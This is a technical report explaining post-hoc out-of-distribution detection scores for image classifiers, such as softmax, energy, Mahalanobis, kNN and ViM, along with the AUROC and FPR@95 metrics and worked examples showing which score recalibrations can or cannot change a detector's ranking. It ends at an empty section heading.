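# Post-hoc score recalibration for out-of-distribution detection, and why it cannot restore separation lost from a network's features

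## How out-of-distribution detectors score inputs and how they are judged

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a model in use receives a kind of input that its training data did not contain. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. When an ordinary classifier is given a picture of something that is not on its list, it still returns a class from the list, often with high confidence.

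In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the classes and conditions on which the network was trained, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs do not. Benchmarks mostly separate the two by class. For an animal classifier with a dog class, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats a blurry photograph of a dog as ID, because the classifier can still label it correctly, and a photograph of a car as OOD.

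### From pixels to a score

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) fine-tuned ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, to sort photographs of apple leaves into five classes, one for healthy leaves and one for each of four diseases. Suppose this network receives a photograph of a flower.

Its layers convert the pixels, in stages, into a vector of 512 numbers just before the final layer. These are the features of the input, *h* for short; many papers call the same vector the embedding. The final layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights *W* and adds a constant vector *b*:

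$$z = Wh + b$$

The result *z* has one number per class, here five. These raw outputs are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier returns the class with the largest probability, so the flower comes out as, say, a leaf with rust.

A detector computes a score *S(x)* from the logits, the features or both, and compares it with a threshold λ. If *S(x)* ≥ λ, the system accepts the input as in-distribution (ID). Otherwise it rejects the input and may pass it to a person. In this report, a higher score means a more ID-like input, but some papers, including that of Zhang and colleagues, use the opposite sign.

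A post-hoc detector works on a trained network without changing its weights, so the classifier's accuracy on ID inputs stays the same. It also avoids retraining, which *SABRE* (2026), a paper on choosing among detectors, describes as costly and unstable.

### Scores computed from the logits

The oldest of the standard scores is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

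$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c p_c$$

A classifier's top probability is a poor measure of its confidence. One classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The score still separated noise from digits fairly well, because real digits usually received an even higher probability. Detection depends much more on in-distribution inputs scoring above out-of-distribution inputs than on the absolute values of the scores.

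Softmax has a property that costs it information: adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Two later scores keep the overall level of the logits. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, simply took the largest logit:

$$S_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_c z_c$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, took the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, or log-sum-exp:

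$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

The name comes from physics, where energy is the negative of this quantity. Low energy therefore goes with ID inputs, and the minus sign disappears once the score has to be higher for ID. (The published formula also has a temperature parameter, here set to 1.)

A toy network with three classes, scab, rust and healthy, shows how the scores differ. For a leaf with obvious scab, the network outputs logits of 5, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 152.1. The maximum softmax probability is 148.4 / 152.1 = 0.976, and the energy score is the natural logarithm of 152.1, or 5.02. The table adds two more invented inputs.

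| Input | Logits (scab, rust, healthy) | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf with obvious scab | 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | 5 | 5.02 |
| Flower | 2, −2, −3 | 0.976 | 2 | 2.02 |
| Leaf that could have scab or rust | 5, 5, 0 | 0.498 | 5 | 5.70 |

Each of the flower's logits is three lower than the scabbed leaf's, so the two inputs have the same softmax probabilities but different maximum logits and energy scores. Liu and colleagues show a real pair that is nearly like this. Their network, trained on the ten everyday classes of the CIFAR-10 image set, gave a softmax confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

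The ambiguous leaf shows a different weakness of the maximum softmax probability. The leaf is a familiar input, but two similar classes split the probability between them, so the maximum falls by half. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that this happens often in networks with hundreds of fine-grained classes. They found that the maximum logit had almost no advantage over the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10, but a large one on a network that distinguishes 365 kinds of scene.

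The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the difference between ID and OOD inputs.

### Scores computed from the features

Distance-based detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. They assume that OOD inputs lie relatively far from ID inputs in feature space.

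Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance. For each class *c* they averaged the features of its training images to get a class mean μ<sub>c</sub>. They then estimated one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all the classes, which describes how widely features scatter around their class mean in each direction. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that scatter:

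$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \left[ -(h-\mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c) \right]$$

The covariance matrix matters because the same displacement can be more unusual in some directions than in others. If features have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along a second, independent axis, a point 2 units from the mean has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1 along the first axis and 16 along the second.

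The method treats each class as a Gaussian cloud, and real features need not form one. When Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test for normality on the features of each class, the features failed it. Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It scales every feature vector to length one, stores the scaled vectors of the training set, and finds the *k*-th closest of them to the new input:

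$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\left\lVert \tilde h - \tilde h_{(k)} \right\rVert, \qquad \tilde h = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The subscript (*k*) marks the *k*-th nearest stored vector. The user chooses *k*; Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

Features can hold information that the logits lack. The apple-leaf network's final layer maps 512 numbers to five, so the features can change in at least 507 independent directions without affecting any logit, or any score computed from the logits alone. The drawback of distances between features is that they ignore the final layer's weights, which encode what distinguishes one class from another.

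ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the two kinds of information. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, first shift the origin of the feature space so that the constant *b* drops out. They then find the main ID subspace, the small set of directions along which the training features extend furthest. Whatever part of a new feature vector lies outside that subspace is its residual, *r*, and a long residual suggests an OOD input. With the sign turned so that higher means ID, the score is

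$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_c e^{z_c} - \alpha \lVert r \rVert$$

which is the energy score minus a penalty for straying from the subspace. The constant α puts the two terms on a common scale: it is the average maximum logit on training images divided by their average residual length. In the published version α‖*r*‖ serves as the logit of an imaginary extra class, and the softmax probability of that class is the OOD score. Apart from the reversed sign, it puts inputs in the same order as the formula above.

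### AUROC and FPR@95

These scores live on incompatible scales. A maximum softmax probability lies between 0 and 1, while a Mahalanobis score can be any number from zero downwards. Researchers therefore compare detectors by how well they order inputs, and the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs that a detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs that it accepts, as the threshold moves from one extreme to the other. The area under it has a simple meaning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores above a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting as half:

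$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{ID}}) > S(x_{\text{OOD}})\big)$$

A detector that guesses gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

One can compute AUROC by hand for a small set. Suppose three leaves score 9, 7 and 4, and three flowers score 6, 3 and 2, giving nine leaf-flower pairs. The leaves with 9 and 7 score higher than all three flowers. The leaf with 4 scores higher than the flowers with 3 and 2 but lower than the one with 6. The leaf scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or 88.9%.

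FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. With only three leaves, accepting at least 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold can be no higher than 4. At a threshold of 4, the flower that scores 6 is accepted and the other two are rejected, so FPR@95 is one third.

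AUROC and FPR@95 can disagree. When Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network against the house-number photographs, replacing the maximum softmax probability with the energy score improved FPR@95 from 48.49% to 35.59% but worsened AUROC from 91.89% to 90.96%. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use, whereas FPR@95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring few per cent of ID inputs. Published FPR@95 figures can also mislead, because their value depends on whether the 95% refers to ID or OOD inputs. AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, stays the same if one counts the OOD inputs as the positives and flips the sign of the score.

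### Near-OOD and far-OOD test sets

A detector's AUROC depends on which collection of OOD inputs is chosen for the test. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of what became the usual benchmark, divided these collections into near-OOD and far-OOD. Near-OOD images differ from the ID images almost only in what they depict, while far-OOD images also come from an obviously different domain.

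The current version of OpenOOD tests networks trained on CIFAR-10 against two near-OOD sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain small photographs of other kinds of objects. The far-OOD sets include handwritten digits, house numbers and surface textures. For ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, similarity in meaning does not cleanly separate near from far, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. On a standard ResNet-50, the maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 76.02% on the near group and 85.23% on the far group. Grouping the sets by difficulty partly builds in such a gap.

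Inputs that look very different from the training data can still be hard to detect. Shah tested the apple-leaf classifier with flowers as the near-OOD set and cars and textures as the far-OOD sets. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, AUROC was 77.5% on textures, 48.2% on cars and 41.5% on flowers. An AUROC below 50% means that a randomly chosen OOD image scored higher than a randomly chosen leaf more often than not.

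OpenOOD also standardised steps that earlier papers had neglected. Its maintainers removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR classes, and they keep a separate set of OOD images for tuning a detector's settings, whereas several older methods had tuned on the test images themselves. The framework is still in general use. *TriScore* (2026), for example, uses it to compare a new post-hoc score with 15 others.

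Zhang and colleagues found that no detection method led on every dataset, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, link how detectors rank to the features a network has learned. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, ran 21 post-hoc detectors on eight ImageNet classifiers, using hard OOD images found mislabelled in ImageNet's validation set. Variants of the Mahalanobis distance came first on six of the eight networks, though the margins were small where the paper reports them, and even the best pairing of network and detector had an FPR@95 of 64.4%.

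### Why a deployed system also needs a threshold

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a system in an orchard has to accept or reject every photograph, so someone must choose a threshold λ. The common practice is to score a held-out set of ID images and set λ so that 95% of them pass. Sun and colleagues note that this requires no OOD data, which helps because the people who deploy a system rarely know in advance what unusual inputs it will receive.

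The 95% is a convention, and the right figure depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how often OOD inputs occur. If a detector with an FPR@95 of 30% screens 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are OOD, it correctly rejects 70 of the OOD photographs and wrongly rejects 5% of the 9,900 ID photographs, which is 495. Only about one rejection in eight is correct. Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 reflects this, because both ignore how common OOD inputs are.

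A detector can rank inputs perfectly and still misclassify them because its threshold is wrong. If three leaves score 9, 8 and 7 and three flowers score 3, 2 and 1, AUROC is 100%, yet a threshold of 10 rejects every leaf and a threshold of 0 accepts every flower. Setting λ to 5 classifies all six correctly. In the earlier example, one flower scored 6 and one leaf scored 4, so no threshold separates the leaves from the flowers. A threshold of 3.5 accepts that flower, a threshold of 6.5 rejects that leaf, and a threshold of 5 makes both mistakes.

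## Which score adjustments can change a detector's ranking

Moving a threshold changes which inputs a detector accepts but not their order. Changing the scores can change their order, depending on how the change treats different inputs. Papers on OOD detection use the word "calibration" for several quite different changes. In the word's older sense, a classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct.

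| Operation | Example | Can it reverse two inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| The same increasing function of every final score | Subtract 3 from every energy score | Never |
| A temperature on the logits before scoring | Divide all logits by 1,000, then take the maximum softmax probability | Yes, for most scores |
| A shift or stretch that differs by class or group | Add 4 to the score of every input classified as rust | Yes, if the inputs belong to different groups |
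| A factor computed from each input's features | Divide each score by the length of that input's feature vector | Yes |

### One increasing function for every score

Let *g* be a strictly increasing function, so that a larger input always gives a larger output. For any two inputs *x* and *y*,

$$S(x) > S(y) \iff g(S(x)) > g(S(y))$$

and equal scores stay equal. AUROC depends only on the order within each ID-OOD pair, and *g* leaves every pair as it was, so AUROC cannot change.

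The whole ROC curve also stays the same. The inputs with *S(x)* ≥ λ are exactly those with *g(S(x))* ≥ *g*(λ), so every threshold λ on the old score has an equivalent threshold *g*(λ) on the new one. FPR@95 is read from one point on the curve, so it does not change either.

Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive constant, taking a logarithm, and fitting an increasing logistic curve that turns scores into estimated probabilities all preserve the detector's ranking. They change its decisions only when the threshold stays fixed. If every score drops by 3 and the threshold remains at 5, the detector makes the same decisions as it would with the old scores and a threshold of 8.

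The function has to be strictly increasing to preserve the ranking. In the earlier example, the leaves score 9, 7 and 4, the flowers score 6, 3 and 2, and AUROC is 8/9. Capping every score at 5 gives the top two leaves the same score as the top flower. Two correct pairs become ties, which count as half, and AUROC falls to 7/9. Rounding can also create ties. In a ten-class network, when the top logit leads all the others by 20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the maximum softmax probability to exactly 1, so all inputs with a lead at least that large tie.

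### A logit shift for detectors of AI-generated images

A shift that preserves the ranking can still greatly improve accuracy if the threshold was badly placed. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, studied detectors that separate real photographs from AI-generated fakes. The task differs from OOD detection, but it also involves comparing one number per image with a threshold. Each detector outputs a logit and labels the image fake if the logit is above zero. Fakes from generators absent from the training data tend to get lower logits than the fakes the detector learned from, so many fall below zero and pass as real.

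The remedy is to subtract one number, α, from every logit. This is the same as moving the threshold from zero to α, because *f(x)* − α is above zero exactly when *f(x)* is above α. There are two ways to choose α, and both use 100 images drawn at random from each test set, about 1% of it. One uses the images' labels to estimate how the logits of real and fake images are distributed, then puts α where the sum of the two error rates is smallest. The other ignores the labels and puts α near the average logit.

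They tested both versions on nine existing detectors and averaged the results over ten runs. On a benchmark with fakes from 16 generators, average accuracy rose for every detector, by 1.6 to 10.1 percentage points with labels and by 0.9 to 7.8 without. On GenImage, a benchmark with eight generators, the gains were 4.9 to 16.2 points with labels and 1.5 to 15.8 without.

The detector RINE gained the most, with its accuracy on GenImage rising from 81.78% to 97.94%. On fakes from one generator, GLIDE, its accuracy rose from 53.24%, barely better than guessing, to 97.34%. RINE's logits already separated these fakes from real photographs almost perfectly, but zero was the wrong threshold. Shifting the logits could not change RINE's AUROC.

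The theory supports using a single number less strongly than these results do. Yang and colleagues assume that an image's probability among new fakes differs from its probability among training fakes by roughly the same factor for every image. If that factor were exactly the same for every image and both distributions covered the same images, it would have to be 1, because each distribution's probabilities sum to one.

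The shift did not help on some fakes. FreDect, a detector that looks for unusual frequency patterns, was 49.87% accurate on a test set made up half of real images and half of fakes from a generator called VQDM. After the labelled version of the correction, it was 49.40% accurate. Answering "real" every time would have scored 50%.

Chameleon, a harder benchmark, contains nearly 15,000 real photographs and about 11,000 fakes that human annotators had mistaken for photographs. The logits of real and fake images overlapped heavily for all nine detectors. Seven of them started with accuracies between 57% and 59%, about what a detector would get by calling every image real. The shift brought the nine detectors to between 58.8% and 67.4% when it used labels, but made three of them worse when it didn't. Yang and colleagues conclude that moving a threshold may not be enough in such cases.

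### Temperature can reorder inputs

A temperature *T* is a positive number that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_c(T) = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, but the predicted class stays the same because the largest logit remains the largest. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), Liang, Li and Srikant made temperature part of an OOD detector called ODIN and tried values up to 1,000. Confidence calibration uses a much lower temperature, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

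Temperature scaling can change the ranking even though every input gets the same *T*, because it divides the logits by *T* before the softmax exponentiates them. The table gives the maximum softmax probability of two invented inputs.

| Temperature | Logits (5, 4.9, −5) | Logits (3, 0, 0) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.91 | (3, 0, 0) |
| 5 | 0.473 | 0.477 | (3, 0, 0) |
| 10 | 0.424 | 0.403 | (5, 4.9, −5) |
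| 1,000 | 0.3345 | 0.3340 | (5, 4.9, −5) |

At temperature 1, (5, 4.9, −5) splits the probability almost evenly between its two high logits, while (3, 0, 0) gives most of it to one class. At higher temperatures, the very low third logit of (5, 4.9, −5) has more effect, and the order of the two inputs flips at a temperature of about 5.3. The flip helps detection if (5, 4.9, −5) is the ID input and hurts it if (5, 4.9, −5) is the OOD input.

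One can work out what the score measures at high temperature. Let *K* be the number of classes, *z*<sub>max</sub> the top logit and *z̄* the mean of all the logits. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the exponential of the top logit gives

$$\frac{1}{p_{\max}(T)} = \sum_j e^{-(z_{\max}-z_j)/T}$$

When *T* is large, every exponent is close to zero, and the exponential of a small number −*u* is about 1 − *u*. The sum is then approximately

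$$K - \frac{1}{T}\sum_j (z_{\max}-z_j) = K\left[1 - \frac{z_{\max}-\bar z}{T}\right]$$

and turning the fraction over again gives

$$p_{\max}(T) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left[1 + \frac{z_{\max}-\bar z}{T}\right]$$

Since *K* and *T* are the same for every input, the ranking depends only on the top logit minus the mean logit. That difference is 3.37 for (5, 4.9, −5) and 2 for (3, 0, 0), which agrees with the last row of the table. If two inputs have the same difference, their order depends on the smaller terms that the approximation drops.

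Other researchers have used this difference directly. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, derived it from a standard measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from being equal across classes. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed LogitGap, the average gap between the top logit and each of the others. This equals *K*/(*K* − 1) times the difference between the top logit and the mean logit, so it ranks inputs exactly as the maximum softmax probability does in the limit of high temperature. A second version uses only the highest few logits and can rank inputs differently.

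Whether a higher temperature helps depends on the logits below the top one. Suppose an ID input and an OOD input have the same maximum softmax probability at temperature 1. *The Open-World Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for OOD Intent Classification* (2022), which studies text classifiers, proves that at any temperature above 1 the ID input's maximum probability will be equal or higher if its remaining logits are more uneven. For example, ID probabilities of 0.714, 0.279 and 0.007 become 0.58, 0.36 and 0.06 at temperature 2, while OOD probabilities of 0.714, 0.143 and 0.143 become 0.53, 0.24 and 0.24. The paper reports this unevenness in its ID inputs. If the OOD inputs had the more uneven logits, the same proof implies that a higher temperature would be harmful.

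The effect of temperature also depends on the score. Temperature scaling divides the maximum logit by *T*, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. With two classes, the maximum softmax probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, so temperature cannot change its ranking either.

The energy score behaves differently. With a temperature it becomes *T* times the log-sum-exp of the divided logits, and for large *T*

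$$T\log\sum_j e^{z_j/T} \approx T\log K + \bar z$$

The first term is the same for every input, so the energy score ranks inputs by their mean logit alone. Liang and colleagues found that mean logits were often similar for ID and OOD inputs in the model they examined. This would explain why ID and OOD inputs became harder to tell apart when Liu and colleagues raised the energy score's temperature from 1 to 1,000.

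It is hard to tell from the ODIN results how much temperature helps in practice, because ODIN also shifts each image's pixels in the direction that raises its softmax score. On a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against cropped Tiny ImageNet images, the two steps together cut FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3% and raised AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. The survey attributes more of the improvement in general to temperature. Liu and colleagues later ran ODIN on a different network with six OOD sets and found much smaller average gains in AUROC, from 90.90% to 91.09% for CIFAR-10 and from 75.53% to 77.43% for CIFAR-100.

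### Shifts by group and factors by input

Shifting scores by a different amount for each group can reorder inputs from different groups. Suppose that among the pictures classified as scab, a leaf scores 9 and a flower scores 6, while among those classified as rust, a leaf scores 4 and a flower scores 2. The leaf scores higher, as it should, in three of the four leaf-flower pairs, but the rust leaf at 4 scores below the scab flower at 6.

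Adding 4 to both rust scores makes them 8 and 6. Both leaves then score above both flowers, which raises AUROC from 75% to 100%. Adding 8 instead makes them 12 and 10, which puts the rust flower above the scab leaf and keeps AUROC at 75%. Only a limited range of shifts helps, and finding it takes some information about how the groups' scores compare. Recentring each task's scores in continual learning, where one network learns new classes in stages, is a shift of this kind.

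A group shift cannot reorder two inputs in the same group. If a flower classified as rust scores above a leaf classified as rust, the flower stays ahead when the same number is added to both scores or both are multiplied by the same positive number. The fixed order within groups therefore limits the AUROC that shifting and stretching final scores can reach. Shifting the logits class by class is less restricted because it can change which class supplies an input's score.

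Scaling scores by a factor computed separately for each input can change their ranking. Suppose one input has a maximum logit of 6 and a feature vector with norm 3, and another has a maximum logit of 4 and a feature vector with norm 1. Dividing each maximum logit by the feature norm gives 2 and 4, which reverses the order. Activation-scaling methods also compute a factor for each input.

The length of the feature vector is a natural candidate for such a factor because it is already part of every logit. If one ignores the constant *b*, each logit is the length of the features, times the length of that class's weight vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. Tian and colleagues used this to split the top logit minus the mean logit into two factors:

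$$z_{\max}-\bar z = \lVert h\rVert\left(\max_j \lVert w_j\rVert\cos\varphi_j - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert w_j\rVert\cos\varphi_j\right)$$

Here *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight vector of class *j*, and φ<sub>j</sub> is its angle to the features *h*. They associate the length ‖*h*‖ with style changes, such as added noise, and the bracket with changes in what the picture shows. Dividing by ‖*h*‖ leaves only the bracket. This can help if feature length mostly adds random variation to the ranking, but it discards useful information if OOD inputs tend to have shorter feature vectors.

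### Corrected pairs and spoiled pairs

An adjustment that reorders inputs can put wrong pairs right and right pairs wrong. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, turned this into an exact account of any change in AUROC. For a random ID input and a random OOD input, let *M* be the ID score minus the OOD score before the adjustment, and *M′* the same difference afterwards. If there are no ties,

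$$\Delta\text{AUROC} = P(M \le 0,\ M' > 0) - P(M > 0,\ M' \le 0)$$

The first probability is the share of pairs whose order the adjustment corrects, and the second is the share whose correct order it reverses. If there are ties, we also add half the change in the share of tied pairs.

The formula shows why an adjustment can lower AUROC even when it raises ID scores more than OOD scores on average. In the earlier example, the leaves score 9, 7 and 4 and the flowers score 6, 3 and 2. Suppose an adjustment raises the best leaf from 9 to 20 and the middle flower from 3 to 8. The leaves gain 11 points in total and the flowers gain 5. But the best leaf was already above every flower, so raising it corrects no pairs, while the raised flower now outranks the leaves at 7 and 4. Two more of the nine pairs are therefore in the wrong order, and AUROC falls from 8/9 to 6/9.

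For very small adjustments, only pairs that were almost level can switch. Suppose the new score is *S(x)* + η*r(x)*, where *r(x)* is the direction of the change for each input and η is a small number. Under some smoothness conditions, Wang and Xiao proved that

$$\left.\frac{d\,\text{AUROC}}{d\eta}\right|_{\eta=0} = p_M(0)\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_{\text{ID}})-r(x_{\text{OOD}})\,\big|\,M=0\big]$$

The factor *p<sub>M</sub>*(0) is the density of ID-OOD pairs at equal scores, which measures how common near-ties are. The second factor is how much more the adjustment raises the ID score than the OOD score, averaged over tied pairs. Pairs with very different scores do not contribute to the formula, however much their scores change.

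Wang and Xiao also showed that no adjustment can improve AUROC for every choice of ID and OOD data. Suppose *S(x)* > *S(y)* for some pair of inputs, but the adjusted score of *x* is no higher than that of *y*. If the ID distribution contains only *x* and the OOD distribution only *y*, the adjustment lowers AUROC from 100% to 50% for a tie or 0% for a reversal. An adjustment that never lowers AUROC must therefore preserve every strict ordering, which leaves AUROC unchanged if the original score had no ties.

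Distributions with a single input are artificial, and under the theorem an adjustment could help on every dataset that anyone cares about. But the theorem rules out guarantees that make no assumptions about the data. In the LogitGap paper, Liang and colleagues state a theorem that LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than that of the maximum softmax probability when the temperature is above 2(*K* − 1). They take this to guarantee better detection.

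The two inputs from the temperature table are a counterexample to that reading. With three classes, the condition is a temperature above 4. At temperature 5, the maximum softmax probability ranks (3, 0, 0) above (5, 4.9, −5), but LogitGap reverses the order, with gaps of 3 and 5.05. If (3, 0, 0) is the only ID input and (5, 4.9, −5) the only OOD input, any LogitGap threshold that accepts the ID input also accepts the OOD input, while a threshold on the maximum softmax probability can accept only the ID input. A fair comparison of detectors requires both thresholds to accept the same share of ID inputs, which the theorem does not require.

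### A tuned rule that failed on other datasets

Wang and Xiao tested how well a reordering that works on one dataset carries over to others. Their rule changes an input's features before recomputing its score. It scales the features to length one, compares them with stored training features from each class, and moves them in small steps towards the class they resemble most. The new score is the closest resemblance found along the way, so it can only rise or stay the same.

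They chose five steps using one part of an ImageNet-1K validation set and confirmed the gain on a separate part. They then applied the same five-step rule to networks trained on three other datasets, using stored features from each network. All the tests used validation images, with Tiny ImageNet or OpenImage-O as the OOD data.

| ID dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after five steps |
|---|---|---|
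| ImageNet-1K, separate part | 71.79% | 72.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.42% | 87.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.26% | 83.84% |
| ImageNet-200 | 88.09% | 87.53% |

AUROC fell in all nine runs on the three other datasets, with three trained networks per dataset. In the first CIFAR-10 run, the rule corrected the ranking of 0.57% of ID-OOD pairs but broke the correct ranking of 2.17%, which lowered AUROC by 1.60 percentage points. AUROC understates the practical harm on CIFAR-10. With the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD images, the detector wrongly rejected 54.7% of ID images on average, up from 39.6%.

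The most similar class did not change on any of the 20,205 paths that Wang and Xiao followed on the three datasets, so drift of the moving features from one class to another probably doesn't explain the result. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, however, they considered only the 20 classes that were closest at the start. The rule worked as designed for each input, but it raised the scores of OOD inputs near the ID scores too much.

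A second experiment examined pairs with nearly equal scores by making a very small change to a different score and measuring how much the ID inputs gained relative to the OOD inputs. Averaged over all pairs, the change favoured ID inputs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, yet mean AUROC fell on all three, by less than 0.03 percentage points. Averaged over only the 5% of pairs with the closest scores, the sign of this relative gain matched the direction of the AUROC change in 14 of 15 runs, including six on ImageNet-1K. Many of those runs shared images, so they are weaker evidence than 15 separate datasets would be. The check also needs OOD examples, which may differ from the inputs a deployed detector meets.

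## Recentring and rescaling the outputs of a fixed classifier

A classifier can give some classes larger logits than others regardless of what the picture shows. For example, if a network labels every pixel of a street photograph, its maximum logit might average 12 on pixels it labels as road and 6 on pixels it labels as train. With a single threshold of 8 on the maximum logit, the detector would reject most of a real train as unknown and accept many unknown objects that the network had labelled as road.

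Suppose a dog is standing on the road. The network labels one of the dog's pixels as road, with a maximum logit of 9, while a pixel on a real train has a maximum logit of 7. The dog pixel scores higher, which is the wrong order. Subtracting each class's average maximum logit gives −3 for the dog pixel and +1 for the train pixel, which corrects the order.

The same subtraction can also reverse a correct ranking. Suppose the network labels a pixel on an unknown object as train, with a maximum logit of 7, and a real road pixel has a maximum logit of 11. After the subtraction, the unknown pixel scores +1 and the road pixel scores −1. Recentring works only if unknown objects labelled as a low-scoring class mostly score low even for that class.

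### Standardizing the maximum logit of each class

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized Max Logits*, found this fault in a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street photographs. They run the trained network over its training images and group the pixels by predicted class. For each class *c*, they compute the mean μ<sub>c</sub> and the standard deviation σ<sub>c</sub> of the maximum logits in that group. The score of a new pixel with predicted class *ĉ* is

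$$S_{\text{SML}}(x) = \frac{\max_c z_c - \mu_{\hat c}}{\sigma_{\hat c}}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation matters when maximum logits vary more for some classes than for others. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 for road and 3.5 for train, and another pixel on the real train has a maximum logit of 2.5. After subtraction alone, the dog scores −3 and this train pixel −3.5, so the dog still ranks higher. After division, the dog scores −2 and the train pixel −1, so the train pixel ranks higher.

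The method needs no OOD data and does not change the predicted classes. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, a test with real obstacles on roads, standardization raised AUROC from 92.00% to 96.54%. When the detector caught 95% of obstacle pixels, the share of ordinary pixels it wrongly flagged fell from 38.13% to 15.46%. This version of FPR@95 counts errors on ID inputs, the reverse of the definition used elsewhere in this report. Pixels with the same predicted class keep their order, so the whole AUROC gain came from pairs with different predicted classes. The experiment applied recentring and rescaling together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

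Of two further steps, one replaces the scores along the borders between predicted classes with scores from nearby pixels, and the other smooths the scores over a wider area. Together they raised AUROC only slightly more, to 96.89%. Applied to raw maximum logits, the same two steps lowered AUROC by 0.51 percentage points. Averaging the scores of neighbouring pixels makes little sense when scores are not comparable between classes.

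The full method also raised AUROC on three other networks, by 4.3 to 5.8 points over the maximum logit. On Road Anomaly, a harder collection of 60 photographs from the web, AUROC rose from 77.97% to 81.96%.

### Subtracting the average of each logit

*TriScore* applies a related correction to ImageNet classifiers. Its detector combines three signals, one of which is an energy score computed from recentred logits. The procedure averages the logits of up to 5,000 ID images, which gives one mean μ<sub>c</sub> for each class, and subtracts these means from the logits of every new image. With the temperature set to 1 and the sign turned so that higher means ID, the score is

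$$S_{\text{centred}}(x) = \log\sum_c e^{z_c-\mu_c}$$

*TriScore* averages each class's logit over all ID images, whereas Jung and colleagues average it only over images where it is the highest logit. Since only about one ImageNet image in a thousand belongs to any given class, the *TriScore* mean mostly reflects how large that class's logit is on images of other classes.

Recentring alone did not improve detection. Averaged over four networks and five OOD sets, AUROC was 81.82% with the ordinary energy score and 81.27% with the recentred one. Recentring lowered AUROC by about 2 points on ResNet-50 and changed it by less than 0.3 points on each of the other three networks. The largest drop, from 72.08% to 68.10%, was on ResNet-50 with SSB-Hard, a near-OOD set. *TriScore* therefore presents the recentred energy as a component to combine with other signals, not as a replacement for the ordinary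 energy score.

No experiment shows why class-wise correction helped on street scenes but not here. One reason could be that the means measure different things. Another could be that street scenes contain far more road than train, whereas most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of images. The street-scene method also divides by the spread of each class.

### Scaling each input by a factor from its features

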